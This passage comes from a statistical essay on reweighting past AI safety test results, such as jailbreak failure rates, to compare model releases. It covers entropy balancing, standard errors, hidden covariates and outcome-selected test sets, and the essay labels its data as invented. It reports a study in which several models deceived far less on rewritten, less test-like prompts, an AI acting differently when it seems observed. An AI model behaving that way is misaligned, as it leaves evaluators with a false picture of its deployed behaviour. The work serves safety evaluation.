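$$0.48 \times 1\% + 0.32 \times 4\% + 0.02 \times 10\% + 0.18 \times 30\% \approx 7.4\% .$$

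Balancing only the two overall shares still gives 6.0%, because the calculation doesn't use the 18%. If release B fails on 5.0% of these prompts, it improves on release A by 2.4 percentage points, but the evaluator would report an improvement of 1.0 point.

A balance table that includes the joint share would show the problem, because multi-turn jailbreaks make up 10% of the weighted old set and 18% of the new one. Researchers often divide such a gap by the characteristic's standard deviation and worry if the result is above 0.1. Here the result is about 0.21. Hainmueller notes that statisticians disagree about the best measure. Some use significance tests, while others object to them or consider the usual cutoffs too lenient.

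For a safety comparison, a more useful measure of the gap is how far it could move the failure rate. Release A fails on 30% of multi-turn jailbreaks, 17 points more than the 13% expected if the effects of jailbreaks and extra turns simply added up. Multiplying the 8-point gap by 17 points gives an error of about 1.4 points, which is the difference between 7.4% and 6.0%. The same gap in a characteristic unrelated to failure would cause no error.

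Adding the joint share to the list of targets brings the estimate to 7.4%. Here, the extra target also raises the effective sample size from 471 to 519, which can happen because entropy balancing minimizes relative entropy rather than maximizing the effective sample size.

The number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added. In his analysis of the job-training study, Hainmueller started with 10 variables and, after adding squares and pairwise combinations, balanced 52 terms. The estimated effect on earnings moved from −$8,506 to +$1,571, close to the experiment's $1,794. But he had 15,992 people to weight, and an evaluator with 1,000 prompts can't balance nearly as many terms. The evaluator could reasonably check every pair of characteristics and add only those that could shift the failure rate by more than, say, a quarter of a percentage point. Because this check uses release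 A's recorded failures, the evaluator should set the threshold in advance and publish the estimate with and without the additions.

### The standard error of the adjusted difference

In the original example, the weights relative to the average are 1, 4, 0.25 and 1 for the four types of prompt. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{400 \times 1^2 + 100 \times 4^2 + 400 \times 0.25^2 + 100 \times 1^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}125} \approx 471 .$$

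Weighting costs more than half of the information by this measure. For the standard error of the weighted failure rate, a simple formula treats the weights as fixed:

$$\text{SE}(\hat m) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,(Y_i - \hat m)^2} .$$

As before, $Y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the weights sum to 1. The result is 0.98 percentage points. Release B's standard error is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 1{,}000}$, or 0.69 points. Combining them gives

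$$\sqrt{0.98^2 + 0.69^2} \approx 1.2 .$$

| Comparison (invented data) | Release A | Release B | Difference | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.8% | 5.0% | 2.8 points | 1.1 | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Weighted | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 point | 1.2 | −1.3 to 3.3 |

After weighting, the data no longer clearly show that release B is safer. The standard error barely grew, so the main reason is the smaller difference.

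A standard error based on the effective sample size would have been somewhat larger for release A, about 1.1 points, because the effective sample size doesn't depend on which prompts fail. A larger effective sample size also doesn't always mean a more precise estimate. In the variant with 18% multi-turn jailbreaks, matching the joint share raises the effective sample size, but it also raises the standard error of the difference, to about 1.3 points, because it puts more weight on prompts whose results vary a lot.

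It also helps to see which failures matter most:

| Prompt type (invented data) | Failures | Points added by each failure | Share of release A's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, single-turn | 4 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Plain, multi-turn | 4 | 0.4 | 65% |
| Jailbreak, single-turn | 40 | 0.025 | 2% |
| Jailbreak, multi-turn | 30 | 0.1 | 28% |

Four failures on plain multi-turn prompts contribute 1.6 of the 6.0 points. If the judge was wrong about one of them, the estimate falls to 5.6%. Dobi and colleagues use a check that flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations. When an alert goes off, experts review the most influential cases before anyone accepts the change as real. For release A, an evaluator can likewise have a person read the four failed responses.

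### Refitting, clustering and uncertain targets

The formula above is only approximate because the weights depend on which old prompts were sampled. According to *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025), standard errors that ignore this were too large in some settings and too small in others. *On matching-adjusted indirect comparison and calibration estimation* (2021) found in simulations that its own standard errors could be too small when there were many covariates for the sample size or when the two populations differed a lot.

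Bootstrapping deals with this by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data:

1. Draw 1,000 old prompts at random from the old set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Solve for the weights again and recalculate the weighted failure rate.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them give a confidence interval.

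In the invented example, refitting should make little difference. A large-sample formula that allows for it gives 0.95 points instead of 0.98. If the program fails to find weights in many of the resamples, the evaluator should report how often. Frequent failures are a sign of poor overlap, and discarding the failed runs could make the interval too narrow.

Resampling single prompts assumes that they are independent, which is rarely true of red teaming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each informed by the last reply, has run one trial. Prompts from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect,

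$$1 + (c - 1)\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the average number of prompts in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster.

Suppose 40 red teamers each wrote 25 of the old prompts and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, which would reduce the effective sample size after weighting from 471 to roughly 140. If the new prompts have the same structure, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.2 to about 2.2 points. The bootstrap handles clusters more directly, by resampling whole red teamers or whole conversations instead of single prompts.

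Several responses to one prompt form a cluster too. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for Claude 2, and the model card reported that 4 of the prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which matters more to users.

The target averages are also uncertain if the 1,000 new prompts stand for a wider population, rather than being the only prompts of interest, because another sample would have slightly different shares. Josey and colleagues warn that treating the averages as fixed then produces too many false positives. An evaluator with individual records for the new prompts can resample them as well, recalculating both the targets and release B's failure rate each time. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate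 shift* (2026) studies the harder case where only sample averages are available, and works out how the entropy balancing estimate behaves in large samples.

The size of the target sample affects the precision of the weighted rate. If someone had hand-labelled only 100 of the new prompts to find the shares of jailbreaks and multi-turn prompts, the standard error of release A's weighted rate would rise from 0.95 to about 1.2 points.

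### Failures near 1 in 100,000

Some serious failures are too rare for entropy balancing to help, because when a test finds no failures, every set of weights gives a failure rate of zero. In Williams and colleagues' data, extremist content appeared in 0.1 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5 and 4.6 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. If a model fails on average once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding no failures. The chance is still 90.5% with 10,000 prompts and 36.8% with 100,000.

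Observing no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but weighting makes the limit looser. With $n$ equally weighted prompts, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. With unequal weights that sum to 1, it is about three times the largest weight. In the invented example, plain multi-turn prompts make up 40% of the target, and 100 of them were tested without a failure. That is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% on that type, so the overall limit would be about 1.2%, or 1,200 failures per 100,000.

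Even a much larger set of old results can contain too few failures to estimate a rare failure rate precisely. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 200,000 conversations would produce two failures on average. Because of chance, two observed failures are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. If the weights ranged from 0.25 to 4 times the average, as in the example, the weighted estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 4 per 100,000, depending on which two conversations contained the failures.

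At these rates, the judge's false alarms can also far outnumber the real failures. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, 200,000 conversations would contain about two real failures, and a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable responses would add about 200 false alarms. The weighted results would mostly reflect how the judge's errors vary with the type of prompt. Subtracting the expected false alarms would help only if the evaluator knew the false-alarm rate to within a few per million.

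Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations likely to cause rare failures, then use weights to correct for the oversampling. This could make new tests much more informative, but nobody can collect more of these conversations from a model that no longer runs.

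## How well reweighted scores have matched real results

No published study seems to have used entropy balancing to compare safety results from two model releases. So nobody has shown that a weighted estimate like release A's 6.0% comes close to the old model's actual score on the new prompts. A developer who still has an old model and its prompt-by-prompt results could easily test this by recording the weighted estimate, then running the model on the new prompts and comparing its score with the estimate. OpenAI's WildChat forecasts are the closest work in subject, but they didn't use weights.

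The available evidence comes from similar problems where researchers knew the right answer. Economists have checked entropy balancing against a randomized experiment. Computer scientists have tried related weighting methods on programming tasks, ratings of chatbot replies and mathematics problems.

### A job-training experiment

The job-training data mentioned earlier come from National Supported Work, a US program of the 1970s. It gave people with very poor job prospects, such as ex-offenders and high-school dropouts, up to a year of training and then help finding a job. The program randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, so the difference in their later earnings shows the effect of the training. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys and found that the statistical adjustments of the time often failed to recover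 the experimental result. Researchers have tested new methods on his data ever since.

Hainmueller weighted about 16,000 people from the Current Population Survey to match 185 male trainees on age, education, ethnicity, marital status, and earnings and employment in two earlier years. In an AI safety comparison, the survey respondents correspond to the old prompts and the trainees to the new ones.

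| Method | Estimated effect on 1978 earnings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | $1,794 | $551 to $3,038 |
| Survey group, no adjustment | −$8,506 | not given |
| Survey group, linear regression | $1,159 | −$52 to $2,371 |
| Survey group, genetic matching (best run) | $1,734 | −$298 to $3,766 |
| Survey group, entropy balancing | $1,571 | $97 to $3,044 |

The unadjusted comparison is wrong by $10,300, largely because the surveyed men already earned far more than the trainees. Entropy balancing removes about 98% of that error, though such a close match is partly luck. The interval is almost $3,000 wide, so an estimate several hundred dollars further off would not have been surprising.

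Hainmueller also fitted a million regressions to the data, each with a random selection of the 52 balanced terms. The estimated effect ranged from about −$8,500 to over $4,000 without weights, but was the same in every regression with the entropy balancing weights. This makes it harder for an analyst to pick a regression that gives a flattering result, but the estimate can still be wrong if the covariates leave out something important.

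Imbens and Xu (2024) repeated the exercise with ten methods, including entropy balancing, in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The results depended heavily on the data. With the same trainees and survey, entropy balancing again came close to $1,794. With a second survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the methods' estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then limited this second sample to people with close counterparts in the other group. For these people, the experiment gave an effect of $306, while the estimates from the survey were all negative, but the standard errors were too large for the differences to be significant.

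The experimental result was even harder to reproduce for LaLonde's original sample of 297 male trainees. The experiment gave an effect of $886, but most of the estimates from either survey were negative. The usual test uses a subset of 185 trainees with recorded earnings for 1974, which the original sample lacks. The extra year of earnings probably helps the adjustment, but it is hard to tell how much because the two samples also contain different men.

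Even the successful case fails a simple check. Training that came later can't have changed what people earned in 1975, so its estimated effect on 1975 earnings should be close to zero. Every method produced a large negative estimate with either survey. The check has to leave out 1975 earnings as a covariate, so the failure may only show that they are an essential one. Trainees may also have differed from the surveyed men in ways nobody recorded, such as perseverance. Imbens and Xu worry that the match with the Current Population Survey has given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

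Imbens and Xu also found that a correct average can hide large errors. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate the effect separately for trainees with different characteristics. The experimental data gave effects from −$236 to $3,817. The survey data gave effects from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to have lost money by taking part. These errors roughly canceled out in the average. The two sets of estimates agreed better when they kept only people with good counterparts, which is another reason to check coverage before trusting any weights.

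### Predicting scores on code benchmarks

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, weighted a model's results on one set of prompts to predict the same model's score on another, which is the same task as estimating $m$. They used four models from CodeLlama, an older family of programming models from Meta. They merged eight benchmarks into one pool of 992 tasks and kept a ninth, BigCodeBench, as a separate pool of 1,140. Every prediction goes from one pool to the other, so the study has only one pair of test sets, used in both directions.

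The team embedded each prompt with BERT, an early language model, and trained a neural network on each pool to estimate how common a given embedding is in that pool. A task's weight is its estimated density in the target pool divided by its estimated density in the source pool. The team capped the weights at their 90th percentile and then rescaled them all. Entropy balancing is also meant to approximate this density ratio, but it works by matching averages.

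The predictions of "correctness" were off by an average of 1.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. "Correctness" was measured with CodeBLEU, which scores how closely a program resembles a reference solution, without running it. For pass@1, the share of programs that pass their tests on the first attempt, the average error was 2.15 points. Pass@1 was checked only for the smallest model, because running the tests for the others took too much computing.

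These errors are small, but the weights may have had only a small gap to close. Shi and colleagues don't report how far off the plain source average would have been. Some of their other results give a good idea of it:

| Error in points (0–100 scale) | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, linear regression, from BigCodeBench | −0.5 | −2.2 | −3.4 | +0.9 |
| Correctness, linear regression, to BigCodeBench | +0.5 | +2.2 | +3.4 | −0.9 |
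| Security, weighting, from BigCodeBench | −3.9 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Security, weighting, to BigCodeBench | +4.3 | +4.0 | +4.3 | +4.1 |

If one pool's average is used as the prediction for the other, the errors in the two directions are equal in size and opposite in sign. The linear regression errors have exactly this pattern. Ridge regression and a maximum entropy model gave nearly the same numbers, so all three methods were probably returning little more than the source average. If so, the unadjusted error was about 1.7 points, and weighting reduced it by only 0.6.

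The security score is the closest of these measures to a safety result because it comes from a program that scans code for vulnerabilities. Its errors are nearly equal in size, at around 4 points, and opposite in sign. The same is true of the two pass@1 errors, at −2.2 and +2.1. The simpler explanation is that weighting hardly changed these scores, but the same pattern would appear if weighting had closed the same share of a larger gap in both directions.

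Even the 0.6-point gain depends on tuning against true scores, which an evaluator estimating a retired model's score on new prompts would not have. Shi and colleagues tried five cutoffs for large weights and kept the one with the smallest errors on the target pool. At the other four cutoffs, the average error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, worse than linear regression.

The predictions also got much worse with fewer prompts. When the team drew random subsets of both pools, the average error rose to 1.8 points with 700 tasks in each, 4.0 points with 300 and 10.0 points with 100. Some of that increase is chance, because the average of a small subset varies too. But safety tests are often this small. Anthropic's test of Claude 2, for example, had 328 prompts.

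Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both pools contain similar programming work, and they did not test a shift to another programming language or a very different kind of task. Their study is therefore weak evidence about a change as large as the one in the invented example.

### Ratings from unrepresentative samples

The shift was clearer in the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, where weighting alone did worse than no adjustment on real conversations. They also measured coverage, which is how often a method's 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. Coverage should be about 95% if the intervals are sound. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the coverage as well as the size of the error.

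The comparison included two versions of prediction-powered inference, PPI++ and RePPI. In this approach, an AI system rates many items, and a smaller set of human ratings is used to correct the AI's mistakes. Both versions assume that the human-rated items are a random sample of the target, and the comparison was designed to violate that assumption. In PRISM, the topics differed between source and target. In DICES, where people had rated conversations for safety, each source conversation involved one type of harm, while the target conversations involved several.

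| Method | PRISM error (1–100 scale) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (1–4 scale) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain source average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Predictions plus two-step weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Predictions plus direct weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

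The best method had wider intervals than prediction-powered inference (1.68 points on PRISM, compared with 1.01 for PPI++). But the narrower PPI++ intervals on PRISM were misleading because they never contained the true value.

The last two rows both have the form of the doubly robust estimate described earlier and differ in how they calculate the weights. The two-step version estimates the density ratio and the chance that a rater responds, then divides one by the other, which compounds the errors in both. The direct version looks for the weight function $\beta$ that minimizes a single quantity. If every source item has a rating, that quantity is

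$$E_{\text{source}}\left[\beta(X)^2\right] - 2\,E_{\text{target}}\left[\beta(X)\right] .$$

Suppose $\beta$ is a linear combination of the characteristics $h_k$. Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero then gives

$$E_{\text{source}}\left[\beta(X)\,h_k(X)\right] = E_{\text{target}}\left[h_k(X)\right] ,$$

which is the same balance condition that entropy balancing imposes. Guerdan and colleagues used a neural network for $\beta$, so their weights did not have to match any particular list of averages. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for entropy balancing, at least when an outcome model goes with it.

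The team varied the size of the shift by mixing target conversations into the source sample. The best method's intervals remained reliable under moderate shift, but not under the largest shifts. They also remained reliable as more raters dropped out, while RePPI's intervals often missed the true value at dropout rates like those in the original datasets (about 7% for PRISM and 15% for DICES). On fully synthetic data, some of the simpler methods appeared to improve as dropout increased, but only because the remaining ratings happened to have an average closer to the target's.

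The team made the predicted ratings in these runs by adding noise to the true ratings, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. An evaluator could not count on predictions this good. When language models stood in for human raters on DICES, the correlation with actual human ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Several models still gave coverage similar to that of the artificial ratings, and all of them did better with the new method than with RePPI. An evaluator with old safety results would need a comparable way to predict which prompts the old model fails on.

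### Mathematics problems with altered logic

A weighting method can only correct for differences that appear in its description of the prompts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested this with MATH, a public collection of high-school competition problems, and two altered versions. The simpler version has superficial changes, such as different numbers, and the same method still solves the problems. In the harder version, small changes to the wording alter the logic, so the original method no longer works.

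The team estimated GPT-4.1's performance on two altered versions of the problems from its results on the originals, using weights combined with an outcome model. The estimates were higher than its actual performance on both versions, and the gap was larger for the harder one.

The weights help to explain this. Lin and colleagues repeated the calculation with several ways of describing the text, including word lists, small language models and GPT-4.1 itself. For each, they scaled the weights to average 1 and measured overlap by the average squared weight, which is 1 when every prompt has the same weight. Dividing the number of prompts by this figure gives the effective sample size.

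For most of the text models, the figure for the harder problems was close to 1. Their descriptions of the original and altered problems were so similar that the weights barely changed and could correct very little. GPT-4.1's own descriptions of the two sets differed greatly, and its estimates seemed the least affected by missing information. A word list called Empath gave a large negative figure, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues note that this can indicate a severe lack of overlap.

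The description missed the change that mattered, so the effective sample size was nearly 1,000 out of 1,000, a result that would normally reassure an evaluator. The models that registered almost no difference included BERT, which Shi and colleagues used to describe their programming tasks, and MiniLM, which Guerdan and colleagues used for their conversations. If an evaluator has to rely on automatic descriptions, having a strong current model label the prompts seems better than using a small embedding model. People should still read some of the old and new prompts side by side.

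Some of the shortfall may come from memorization rather than from the text of the problems. GPT-4.1 had probably seen the MATH problems during training, and researchers created the altered versions because they suspected that models were remembering answers. Even a perfect description of a problem would not show whether a model had seen it before, because that depends on the model's training data.

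Lin and colleagues also trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, with and without an allowance for hidden differences. A small allowance worked best for detecting hate speech, where the training comments came from Reddit and the test comments from the social network Gab. The best allowance was about 13 times larger for judging how positive a sentence sounds. The writers of the training sentences in that test had meant to sound positive, while the writers of the test sentences had not, and a writer's intention is only partly visible in the text. The hate-speech result may overstate what weighting can do, because the Reddit comments came from communities chosen for their similarity to Gab's.

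### Which shifts weighting has handled

The clearest success is the job-training data, where the groups differed in recorded characteristics, such as past earnings, that strongly predict future earnings. Matching on two years of past earnings removed nearly all of a very large error. A change in the mix of languages, harm categories or known attack types could be a similar case, provided that these labels separate prompts the old model handles well from those it handles badly. However, reweighting failed with other samples from the same program, so good covariates and exact balance do not guarantee the right answer.

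When Guerdan and colleagues paired weights with reasonably accurate predictions of the outcome, the weights worked for a moderate change in conversation topics. Weights based on text embeddings alone made the estimates worse on both sets of real conversations and improved them slightly at best on the programming tasks.

Weighting did not handle the shift to the altered MATH problems, which were harder even though their descriptions stayed much the same. A new jailbreak technique filed under an old label would probably cause the same problem, and the comparison would then understate any improvement in release B. If the new prompts were easier in some unrecorded way, the comparison would make release B look better than it is.

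None of these studies tested weighting on a rare outcome. They measured earnings, helpfulness ratings and similarity scores, which vary from case to case, so every case adds some information. A weighted failure rate can depend on a handful of failures, so it is likely to be less accurate than the best of these results, even when the evaluator has recorded the right covariates.

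## Differences between prompts and users that the weights miss

In the MATH experiment, most of the text models described the original and altered problems almost identically, although the altered ones were harder. Entropy balancing relies on the assumption that nothing like this has happened. Let $Y$ be 1 if release A fails on a prompt and 0 if it does not, and let $x$ stand for one combination of the balanced covariates, such as "multi-turn jailbreak". The assumption of no unmeasured differences is

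$$P_{\text{old}}(Y=1 \mid X=x) = P_{\text{new}}(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

for every combination $x$ that occurs in the new set. In words, release A fails equally often on old and new prompts that are alike on the covariates. The old records give the left-hand side. Nobody knows the right-hand side, because release A never answered the new prompts, so the data behind the weights can't show whether the assumption holds.

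A hidden characteristic biases the estimate only if it changes release A's failure rate among prompts with the same covariates and is also more common among those prompts in one set than in the other. For a characteristic that a prompt either has or lacks, the size of the error is easy to write down. Let $s_k$ be the share of new prompts of type $k$, $d_k$ the amount the characteristic adds to release A's failure rate on that type, and $u_k^{\text{old}}$ and $u_k^{\text{new}}$ the share of type-$k$ prompts that have it in each set. If the weights match the mix of types exactly, the weighted failure rate is too high by

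$$\sum_k s_k\, d_k \left(u_k^{\text{old}} - u_k^{\text{new}}\right).$$

A negative result means that the estimate is too low.

For language data, Lin and colleagues assume that a model's performance would carry over from one set of prompts to another if the evaluator knew the complete text and every relevant outside fact, such as who wrote it. They add that an evaluator who has only a numerical summary of the text must make the much stronger assumption that nothing outside the summary differs systematically between the two sets. Overlap must also hold for the hidden facts. If no expert had ever tested the old model, knowing which of the new prompts came from experts would not help.

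### An invented example with skilled authors

Suppose that skilled authors wrote half of the old prompts of each type but only a tenth of the new ones, that Release A fails more often on their prompts, and that nobody recorded who wrote which prompts. As before, 100 of the 1,000 new prompts are multi-turn jailbreaks, so the weighted estimate of 6.0% would be right if authorship made no difference.

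| Prompt type (invented data) | New share | A's failure rate, unskilled author | A's failure rate, skilled author | Old set (50% skilled) | New set (10% skilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, single-turn | 40% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Plain, multi-turn | 40% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Jailbreak, single-turn | 10% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Jailbreak, multi-turn | 10% | 19.5% | 40.5% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
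| All, on the new mix | 100% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Skilled authorship raises the failure rate on the four prompt types by 1, 4, 9 and 21 percentage points, an average of 5 points over the new mix. The share of skilled authors drops by 40 percentage points, so the weighted estimate for release A is too high by 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 points. Release A's true failure rate on the new prompts is 4.0%, one point lower than release B's 5.0%, but the weighted comparison makes release B look one point better.

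The usual checks would not reveal the error. The weighted shares of jailbreaks and multi-turn prompts match their targets, the effective sample size is still 471, and an outcome model built on the same covariates would repeat the mistake. Collecting more prompts would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 100,000 prompts in each set instead of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 points in release B's favor, far from the true difference.

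The comparison could equally understate release B's improvement. If skilled authors had written 90% of the new prompts, release A's true rate would be 8.0%, and the comparison would show only a third of the real improvement.

An extra column in each log recording whether the prompt's author was skilled would have been enough to avoid this. With the share of skilled authors as a third target, entropy balancing multiplies the weight of each skilled author's prompt by 0.2 and that of every other prompt by 1.8, on top of the earlier multipliers. The estimate is then 4.0%. The effective sample size falls to about 287, which seems acceptable given that the estimate now has the right sign.

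### Wording that the labels lose

A model that writes a single reply has no access to its user except through the input. Shi and colleagues make the general point that once the model and the scoring are fixed, the distribution of prompts alone determines the expected score. Write $\pi(t)$ for the chance that a fixed model fails on the full input $t$, and $p(t)$ for how often that input occurs. The earlier formula for the failure rate then becomes

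$$F = \sum_t p(t)\,\pi(t).$$

The full input includes the system prompt, earlier turns, results from tools, and anything the product adds, such as notes on the user from past chats. If settings such as temperature and reasoning effort also stay fixed, two people who send the same full input face the same chance of a failure, whatever their skill or motives. An author's skill can therefore affect a test of single replies only through the words they write.

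Reweighting is therefore more promising in the single-reply case, because the missing information is in the stored text and an evaluator who still has the old prompts can label whatever they forgot. It is hard to know what to look for, though, since a label such as "jailbreak, multi-turn, English" covers thousands of inputs with very different values of $\pi(t)$.

An experiment by Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, gives an idea of how much wording can matter. They took 371 role-playing scenarios that give a model an opportunity to deceive someone, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each that looked less like a test. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, picked the most natural-looking version. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and AI judges classified each answer as honest, deceptive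 or a refusal. Two people also classified 500 of the answers and agreed very closely with the judges.

| Change after rewriting (percentage points) | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
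| gpt-oss-20b | +1.3 | −2.7 | +1.3 |

The rewriting was meant to keep each scenario's meaning and risk, and the average scenario got only 6% shorter. Topic, language and number of turns would have looked much the same before and after, so balancing on them would have corrected almost nothing.

These differences shouldn't all be attributed to how test-like the prompts looked, because the rewriting could also change the task. In Xiong and colleagues' printed example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumors about a colleague and asks for the character's next line. In the rewritten version, a user wants advice on doing the same thing. Acting a part and giving advice are different tasks, and a model might reasonably do one and refuse the other. The probe also classed only 26.4% of the rewritten prompts as resembling real use, up from 14.8%. The cause hardly matters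 for reweighting, though, because failure rates moved by up to 39 points for reasons that ordinary labels would not capture.

As with the altered MATH problems, harder wording in the new set makes the weighted rate for release A too low. The useful records are the complete input as the model received it, the template or source of each prompt, and the model's exact version and settings. A developer who stored only the labels cannot add another one later.

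### Testers and users in live conversations

In a live conversation, the next message depends on the person as well as on the model's last reply. Two testers can open with the same sentence and get very different results because one gives up after a refusal and the other keeps going for an hour. Persistence also depends on intent, since a customer will often drop the subject after a refusal, while a red teamer's job is to keep trying. If an evaluator matches old red-teaming records to the opening messages of ordinary users, the estimate for release A in ordinary use will probably be too high, because red teamers push much harder after the same opening.

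The evidence that results vary with the tester is mostly indirect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how much AI helps people at a task, identifies testers' expertise as a variable that is hard to standardize and complicates comparisons between studies. In interviews it cites, 16 people who had run such experiments described participants with very uneven experience of AI and a baseline that kept shifting as the public got used to the tools. The study of Claude users mentioned earlier found a lasting advantage for experienced users on ordinary tasks. None of these sources estimates how much an attack success rate would change with a different team of testers.

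The evidence about persistence is better. According to a UK government announcement, red teamers at the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly 40 times as long. This is progress in safeguards, as the institute says, but it also means that the later models' score would depend heavily on how long the testers kept trying.

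Suppose testers take 400 minutes on average to break the old model and are equally likely to succeed in every minute of trying. They would then succeed in about 14% of one-hour sessions and about 70% of eight-hour sessions. If the old records came from one-hour sessions and the new ones from eight-hour sessions, a new model that failed in 50% of sessions would look far worse than the old one at 14%, although it would be safer.

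Developers who take red teaming more seriously over time will tend to hire better testers and give them more time. When they do, the old records understate how often release A would fail against the new team, and release B looks worse than it is. The bias in the invented example ran in the opposite direction because its new authors were less skilled. To find out which applies, an evaluator needs an anonymous identifier for each tester, their experience, the length of each session, every attempt including the abandoned ones, and the rule for stopping. The evaluator also needs to know whether testers had attacked an earlier release, since practice on release A may carry over to release B.

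With tester identifiers, the evaluator can at least compare testers who worked on the same type of prompt. If their failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests the makeup of the team matters.

### Prompts saved because the old model failed

The most damaging hidden difference arises when prompts were selected for the records using release A's results. Suppose a developer runs release A on 100,000 prompts, and it has a 1% chance of failing on each. It fails on about 1,000, and the developer keeps those as a test set. Release A's recorded failure rate on that set is 100%, but if it answered the same prompts again, it would fail on about ten.

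No weights based on covariates can correct this. All 1,000 remaining records are failures, so release A's weighted failure rate is 100% whatever the weights. Even if release B were an exact copy of release A, it would fail on only 1% of these prompts, and the developer would appear to have eliminated 99% of failures.

Real collections of failures mix bad luck with hard prompts. Suppose that release A always fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts and fails on the others 1% of the time. The developer would save about 199 failures, 99 of which happened by chance. Running release A again on the saved prompts would give a failure rate of about 51%, so an identical copy of release A would seem to have halved the failure rate.

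Partial deletion is harder to spot. Suppose the developer in the invented example had deleted a random half of the prompts that release A passed, to save money on later tests, and kept all 78 failures. The recorded failure rate would rise from 1% to 2.0% on plain single-turn prompts and from 30% to 46% on multi-turn jailbreaks. Weighting the remaining prompts to the new mix of types would then give an overall failure rate of 10.3% instead of 6.0%. A smaller version of this error occurs whenever test writers retire prompts because a model has stopped failing on them and delete the old results too.

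OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, described earlier, are a test set built from past failures. OpenAI does a new run of each model on these prompts, so no model scores 100% just because of how the set was built. However, the choice of prompts still tends to favor the newer model.

Williams and colleagues tried to correct for the unusual difficulty of these prompts. For each type of disallowed content, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating earlier models' scores on the set to their failure rates in actual use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The deployment simulation still came closer to the real rate for six of the nine types, including all four whose real rate had changed at least 1.5-fold. Such a correction seems to work least well when a new model differs from earlier ones, which is when people most want an accurate prediction.

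Collections of failures can still help developers fix known problems. After incidents with a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It found that doing better on those tests led to safer behavior once the model was back in use. But the recorded failures don't measure how often the old model failed.

The bias almost always makes release A look worse and release B look better. To detect it, an evaluator needs to know why each prompt is in the set, which model's failure put it there, and how many prompts the developer screened to find it. The log should also keep the passes. If the developer in the deletion example had recorded that half the passes were missing, the evaluator could count each remaining pass twice and approximately recover the original rates. Entropy balancing on covariates would never produce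 these weights, because they depend on the outcome.

### Prompts that users change because of the release

People write different prompts for different models. When a more capable model is released, users give it new kinds of tasks and stop adding instructions that only the old model needed, and attackers drop methods that no longer work. The new mix of prompts is therefore partly an effect of the release, though evaluators usually treat it as if it would have been the same whichever model was running.

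This changes the meaning of a comparison. In a hypothetical product, the older model fails on 1% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and the newer model fails on 0.5% and 6%. Long tasks make up 10% of what users send to the older model, and 40% of what they send once the newer model arrives.

| Failure rate (invented data) | Prompts written for the older model | Prompts written for the newer model |
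|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Newer model | 1.1% | 2.7% |

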